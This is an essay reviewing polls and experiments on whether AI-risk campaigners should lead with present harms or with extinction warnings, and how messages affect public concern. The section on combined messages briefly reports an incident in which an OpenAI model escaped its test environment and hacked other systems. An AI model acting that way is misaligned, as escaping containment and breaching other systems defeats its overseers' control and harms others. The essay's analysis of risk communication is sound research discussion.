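Campaigners who want governments to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI disagree about what to tell the public. Some would lead with harms people can already see, such as lost jobs or chatbots that endanger children, while others would state the risk of extinction plainly. Experiments show that messages about extinction can raise people's estimates of how likely it is, but none has tested whether people respond more strongly when a message describes a larger disaster.

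### The case for each strategy

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) make the best case for leading with present harms. They argue that governments respond mainly to issues the public ranks highly, and that AI ranks low. They think warnings of extinction won't change this, because people push away reminders of their own death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay most attention to what they can relate to their own lives, such as worries about a child. Google searches fit this account. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed rare even after leading AI researchers and executives signed a public warning in May 2023. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when news reports linked a teenager's suicide to a chatbot.

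Trippenbach and colleagues take the extinction risk seriously and hope that campaigns about present harms will reduce it indirectly. Public anger about a teenager's death could lead to compulsory safety tests, independent audits and liability for developers, and those rules would also cover more dangerous systems. They point to environmental policy, where separate campaigns on air quality, biodiversity and energy security eventually merged into one agenda. But they concede that politicians might stop at something like age limits for chatbots, and that nobody has shown experimentally that these psychological obstacles apply to AI.

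*The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, is harder for them to explain, because they credit it with changing public opinion. They reply that viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and that millions remembered the bombing of cities in the Second World War. If they are right, people can engage with mass death once they have seen something like it, and a serious accident with AI could make messages about extinction more effective.

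Other critics want to talk about present harms because they consider the extinction risk speculative. Hanna and Bender argued this in *Scientific American* in 2023, and *Big bang, low bar* quotes an editorial in *Nature* from the same year that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The usual reply is that a large enough harm deserves attention even if it is unlikely.

Plain warnings point people toward the right policies. Someone who fears losing a job has reason to want retraining or unemployment benefits, but little reason to want the government to halt the training of a dangerous model. Plain warnings are also more honest from campaigners who think extinction is the main danger. If those campaigners talked only about jobs, people who later learned their real motive might stop trusting them.

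### Widespread worry, low priority

By late 2026, most Americans told pollsters that they worried about AI and human survival, but few treated it as a leading political issue. The share who worry depends heavily on the question. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27 per cent of 3,008 registered voters thought in early summer that extinction from AI was likely. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey from October 2025 in which 53 per cent of adults thought AI was somewhat or very likely to destroy humanity. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent were very or somewhat concerned in September that future AI could threaten human survival.

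Opinion probably didn't halve and then nearly triple within a year. The third question also mixes two judgments, since people may be very concerned because they think extinction is likely or because they think it would be terrible even if it is unlikely. None of these polls can show whether people consider extinction much worse than a smaller disaster.

Only 6 per cent of the voters in Jain's poll named AI as one of their two top issues. Another 25 per cent thought extinction likely but didn't name AI, and about 2 per cent did both. So roughly 7 per cent of those who thought extinction likely (2 of 27) named AI as a top issue, compared with about 5 per cent of everyone else (4 of 73). These figures are approximate because of rounding, but thinking that AI will probably wipe out humanity seems to have made almost no difference to whether voters named it as a top issue.

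Few senior congressional staff expected AI to be among voters' top issues in the 2026 midterm elections. In spring 2026, *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (Punchbowl News, 2026) asked them which three issues would matter most to voters. Six per cent chose AI or data centers, and 93 per cent chose inflation and the cost of living. Shortly before the vote, *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm* (Saad, 2026) found that voters' top priorities were the economy, healthcare and the Iran war.

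A low ranking doesn't prove that voters ignore scale, because someone who sees no difference between the parties on AI has little reason to vote on it. In a Pew Research Center (2026) survey, 51 per cent of adults said they agreed with neither party on AI policy. Support for rules is strong when people don't have to choose between issues. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that about eight in ten adults think it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers, so neither strategy starts with a clear advantage on that measure.

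Concern has also grown among liberals. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that the share of liberals concerned about this rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 61 per cent, while the share of conservatives stayed at about 45 per cent. Trippenbach and colleagues saw no strong evidence of growing concern in 2025, so part of their case is now out of date. In September 2026, a researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic resigned and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, according to SmarterArticles. Ortutay and Sanders report that leaders of AI companies have called for a slowdown, which President Trump opposes.

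### A ranking of 18 messages

Trippenbach and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to compare six themes directly: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health, and weapons of mass destruction. They wrote three messages on each theme. In each of 15 questions, people saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling as reasons to act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs scored highest, those about children also did well, and those about existential risk scored lowest.

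The paper's summary says that existential risk did worst in every demographic group, but the detailed results put it fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24 and second worst in some other groups. Messages about weapons of mass destruction, which can also kill enormous numbers of people, did moderately well. A message about an AI therapist who made the speaker doubt reality pulled down the average for mental health, and without it people would have picked that theme's messages as best and worst about equally often. Since one sentence could change a theme's score considerably, three different messages about extinction might have done better.

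A more basic problem is that a ranking of messages doesn't measure their effect. Suppose that in one case the best message makes 10 per cent more people sign a petition and the worst makes 8 per cent more sign, while in another the best message has no effect and the worst puts people off. Respondents could produce the same ranking in both cases, although any of the messages would help a campaign in the first and none would in the second. To tell these cases apart, researchers would have to compare how many people signed after seeing each message with how many signed in a control group that saw none. Trippenbach and colleagues instead asked people to predict what would move them, which people may not know.

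An average preference can also mislead a campaign that needs a few committed supporters. If a warning of extinction turns one reader in 50 into an active campaigner and leaves the rest uninterested, it will rank low on average but may still be the most useful message. Trippenbach and colleagues mention that early warnings of mortal danger moved the existing AI safety community to act, though they consider that community unusual. Their focus groups also raise doubts about the winning theme, jobs. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely connected the risk to their own jobs with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

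The respondents saw messages side by side, whereas a voter usually sees one at a time. In the donation experiments, comparison often moved people toward the option that helped more victims. Here it did not move them toward the largest harm, but they were asked what would make them act, so someone could answer "jobs" and still consider extinction far worse.

Staff from the Seismic Foundation (an advocacy organisation), Blue State (a campaign agency) and the Centre for Future Generations (a think tank that works on AI policy) wrote the paper. They have practical experience of campaigning, but they were also testing a strategy that their paper recommends. An independent team should repeat the survey with new messages.

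### Whether extinction warnings distract from present harms

Critics often say that warnings about extinction from AI distract from harms such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about catastrophic risks from AI. Others read headlines about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in content but not in style.

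Headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause one by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently lower concern about present harms. In the second experiment, ratings of the impact of present harms fell by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, just short of significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.051). In the third and largest experiment, these ratings rose by 0.11, which was not significant.

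These results are consistent with the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues, because a person can rate two dangers at 8 out of 10 but can pick only one message as the most compelling. The experiments are therefore good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about present harms. But much of the worry about distraction concerns institutions, and the experiments can't show whether a newspaper that prints more stories about extinction prints fewer about bias, or whether a parliament with limited time neglects one issue for the other.

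Hoes and Gilardi also came closest to measuring sensitivity to scale. They asked how significant the impact of each outcome would be if it occurred, and participants in the third experiment rated existential risks about the same as present harms. The same people rated both kinds of outcome, so most had the chance to compare them. They may not distinguish the end of humanity from serious but survivable harms, or a scale ending at 10 may leave too little room to express the difference. Someone who gives widespread job losses an 8 can rate extinction only 25 per cent higher, even if they consider it a million times worse.

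If people can worry about both current problems and catastrophe, a campaign can raise both. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups used to test a combined message in July and August 2026. The message began with current problems, moved to an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked other systems, and only then raised catastrophe. An earlier script had relied on warnings from AI executives, which did little to persuade conservatives. The researchers thought the real incident worked better, which fits the explanation that Trippenbach and colleagues gave for *The Day After*. But focus groups are too small to measure an effect, and the second script differed from the first in other ways too, so the results are more useful as a sign of what campaigners are now trying.

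### Fear, hope and higher estimates

For an Oxford master's dissertation, Johanna Roniger randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to a control group or to one of three groups that each read a different article about catastrophic risks from AI. One article was only about the dangers, one stressed promising efforts to reduce them, and one moved from fear to hope. The article about only the dangers raised perceived risk the most. In that group, 9 per cent of people called the existential risk "extremely high", compared with 2 per cent in the control group.

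All three articles raised support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Support was highest after the hopeful article, though the three did not differ significantly. Readers of the hopeful article were more likely to think that regulation would work, and they found the article more credible. The fearful article raised support for a six-month pause in some AI development the most. Believing in a solution may matter as much as being afraid, which would fit with the idea that a sense of futility holds people back. Roniger warns that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses. It also used only one article for each tone, and the hopeful article differed in its facts as well as its tone.

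The Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation that campaigns on such risks, had earlier tested real news articles and videos on 500 American and Dutch adults. Each of ten groups of 50 saw one item and, before and after seeing it, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century. The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent, and videos raised it more than articles did.

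The organisation also counted anyone whose estimate rose as a success and everyone else as showing no effect. Even if the videos did nothing, the success rate would be 33 per cent if a third of people gave a slightly higher answer the second time and a third gave a slightly lower one. The change in the average avoids this problem. But there was no control group, and people who have just watched a warning about AI can easily guess that their second answer is supposed to be higher.

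*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports a larger change after an event at Harvard University in March 2026. Nate Soares spoke for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote, and then discussed it with Greg Kestin and the audience. Kestin raised counterarguments, such as that language models might be easier to align because they learn from human writing. Of about 180 people present, 89 completed matching surveys before and after.

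The mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer. The median rose from 50 to 70 per cent, which overstates the change because people chose from seven ranges and the median moved from the middle of one (40 to 60 per cent) to the middle of the next (60 to 80 per cent). Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimates, and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs, and two lowered them.

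The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and the comparison leaves out half of those present. There was no control group, and one of the paper's two authors gave the talk it evaluated. The question asked people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised both sets of estimates. Kestin and Soares acknowledge the self-selection and the possibility of social pressure. The event probably persuaded some newcomers, at least for the evening, but it is weak evidence of how a similar talk would affect people who had not sought one out.

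### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies varied the number of people a disaster would kill.

| Study | What differed between messages | Control group | Main measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Theme and persuasive tactic | No | Ranking of messages |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Catastrophe, present harms or benefits | Yes | Ratings of capability, likelihood and impact |
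| Roniger | Fearful, hopeful or mixed tone | Yes | Perceived risk and support for policies |
| Existential Risk Observatory | Article or video | No | Estimated chance of extinction |
| Kestin and Soares | Nothing, as everyone attended one event | No | Estimated chance and priority |

These experiments also didn't test remedies from research on donations. No group saw a small disaster next to a large one, answered a question about one person or one town first, or read a familiar comparison for the death toll. Coleman and colleagues' question about a city of one million came close, but it measured priorities and did not test a campaign message. The As-If Machine experiments made a risk feel closer without changing how many people it threatened.

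The four-group design suggested for unit asking would also work here. People would read about an AI accident that kills either 8,000 people or 80 million, with the same cause, stated probability and proposed law in both versions. Half the readers of each version would also receive a remedy, such as a question about an accident in a single town, and everyone would say how much the country should spend on prevention. By the same calculation as for unit asking, about 100 people per group would be enough to detect a rise of only 0.1 in elasticity, because the death tolls are so far apart. Researchers would need far larger groups for a yes-or-no outcome such as signing a petition.

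The results would be more useful if another group read about an accident that kills everyone, since extinction also prevents any future generations and responses to it may not follow the same pattern as responses to smaller disasters. It would also help to add two groups that read about the same death toll but different probabilities, such as 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000. All participants should estimate the probability themselves after reading, because they may find an accident that kills 80 million harder to believe than one that kills 8,000, and this could cancel out any greater concern about the number of deaths.

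Experiments also need to test whether concern about present harms increases with their scale. People rank threats to jobs above extinction, but no study in the table shows whether they care more about ten million lost jobs than about one million. If they don't, leading with jobs instead of extinction would not make their concern more sensitive to scale.

### The unsafe aircraft

A message can make people take a risk more seriously by conveying how bad the outcome would be or by making it seem more likely. Both increase the loss readers expect, but making the outcome seem more likely is a correction only if readers' estimates were too low. The Existential Risk Observatory treated higher estimates as greater awareness. But its participants' average starting estimate for AI alone was already well above what experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament had given for extinction from all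 causes. By raising estimates, the articles and videos moved people further from the tournament forecasts but closer to the 25 per cent given by the worried group in Karger's project on AI.

Campaigners sometimes ask whether you would board an aircraft if half its engineers thought there was at least a 5 per cent chance of a crash. The figure is based on a 2023 survey, cited by Kestin and Soares, in which the median AI researcher put the chance of extinction or a similarly severe outcome at 5 per cent. The comparison helps readers judge that number because 5 per cent sounds small on its own but is appalling for a flight, when passengers expect almost every flight to land safely.

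The comparison with a plane crash makes the probability vivid but conveys almost nothing about the number of deaths. A passenger has the same chance of dying in either case, but a 5 per cent chance of a crash means 10 expected deaths if the aircraft carries 200 people, while a 5 per cent chance of extinction means 400 million. Saying that everyone on Earth is aboard would convey the magnitude without changing the probability.

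The aircraft comparison also relies on assumptions. Engineers have data from millions of past flights, whereas researchers' estimates for AI depend heavily on judgment and on how the survey question is worded. Passengers can refuse to fly, but nobody can opt out of a risk to all humanity. A supporter of rapid AI development could compare it to surgery instead, because patients accept a 5 per cent chance of dying in an operation if their illness is more dangerous. The two comparisons use the same number but lead to opposite conclusions because they make different assumptions about the benefits of going ahead and the harm from waiting.

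Researchers could check whether a comparison makes readers overestimate the probability by asking for their own estimates afterwards. If a message gives a probability of 5 per cent and readers then believe it is 20 per cent, the message has misled them, even if they now support a sensible policy. Their support may also collapse when they learn the original figure. People can be concerned about the risk without a high estimate. Before the Harvard event, 93 per cent of the matched participants agreed that reducing the risk should be a global priority, although 43 per cent put the probability below 40 per cent.

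Conveying magnitude also has limits, because a vivid account of extinction would not settle most disagreements between experts. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to analyze arguments about AI from guests on a popular podcast. Disagreements about existential risk came mainly from different forecasts and different beliefs about causes. For example, the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy both treat extinction as unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will advance and whether people could recover from its failures.

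### When it is fair to make people feel a risk

Appealing to emotion isn't dishonest in itself. A reader who believes there is a 5 per cent chance that everyone will die, and feels nothing, may be responding too weakly. A story can help them take in what they already believe. But the same story might frighten people just as much if the risk were a thousand times smaller. Campaigners could test for this by showing some readers a version with a much smaller probability or death toll. If those readers respond just as strongly, the story should come with figures and a comparison that readers can use.

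Messages about present harms can also exaggerate risk. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that a widely reported suicide leads people to think such deaths are more common than they may be. They still recommend vivid stories of present harms to raise AI's political importance, regardless of how common the harms are. A campaign that follows this advice may overstate a small risk to win support for rules against a larger one. The campaign could reduce this problem by stating how many such cases are known.

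The campaign would also need to be open about the larger risk. Someone who signs a petition to protect children may welcome safety tests that also guard against extinction, or may object to helping a cause they never agreed to support. Members of a coalition often want the same law for different reasons, and this isn't deceptive if each group can find out what the others want. A petition for compulsory safety tests could give both protecting children and preventing extinction as reasons.
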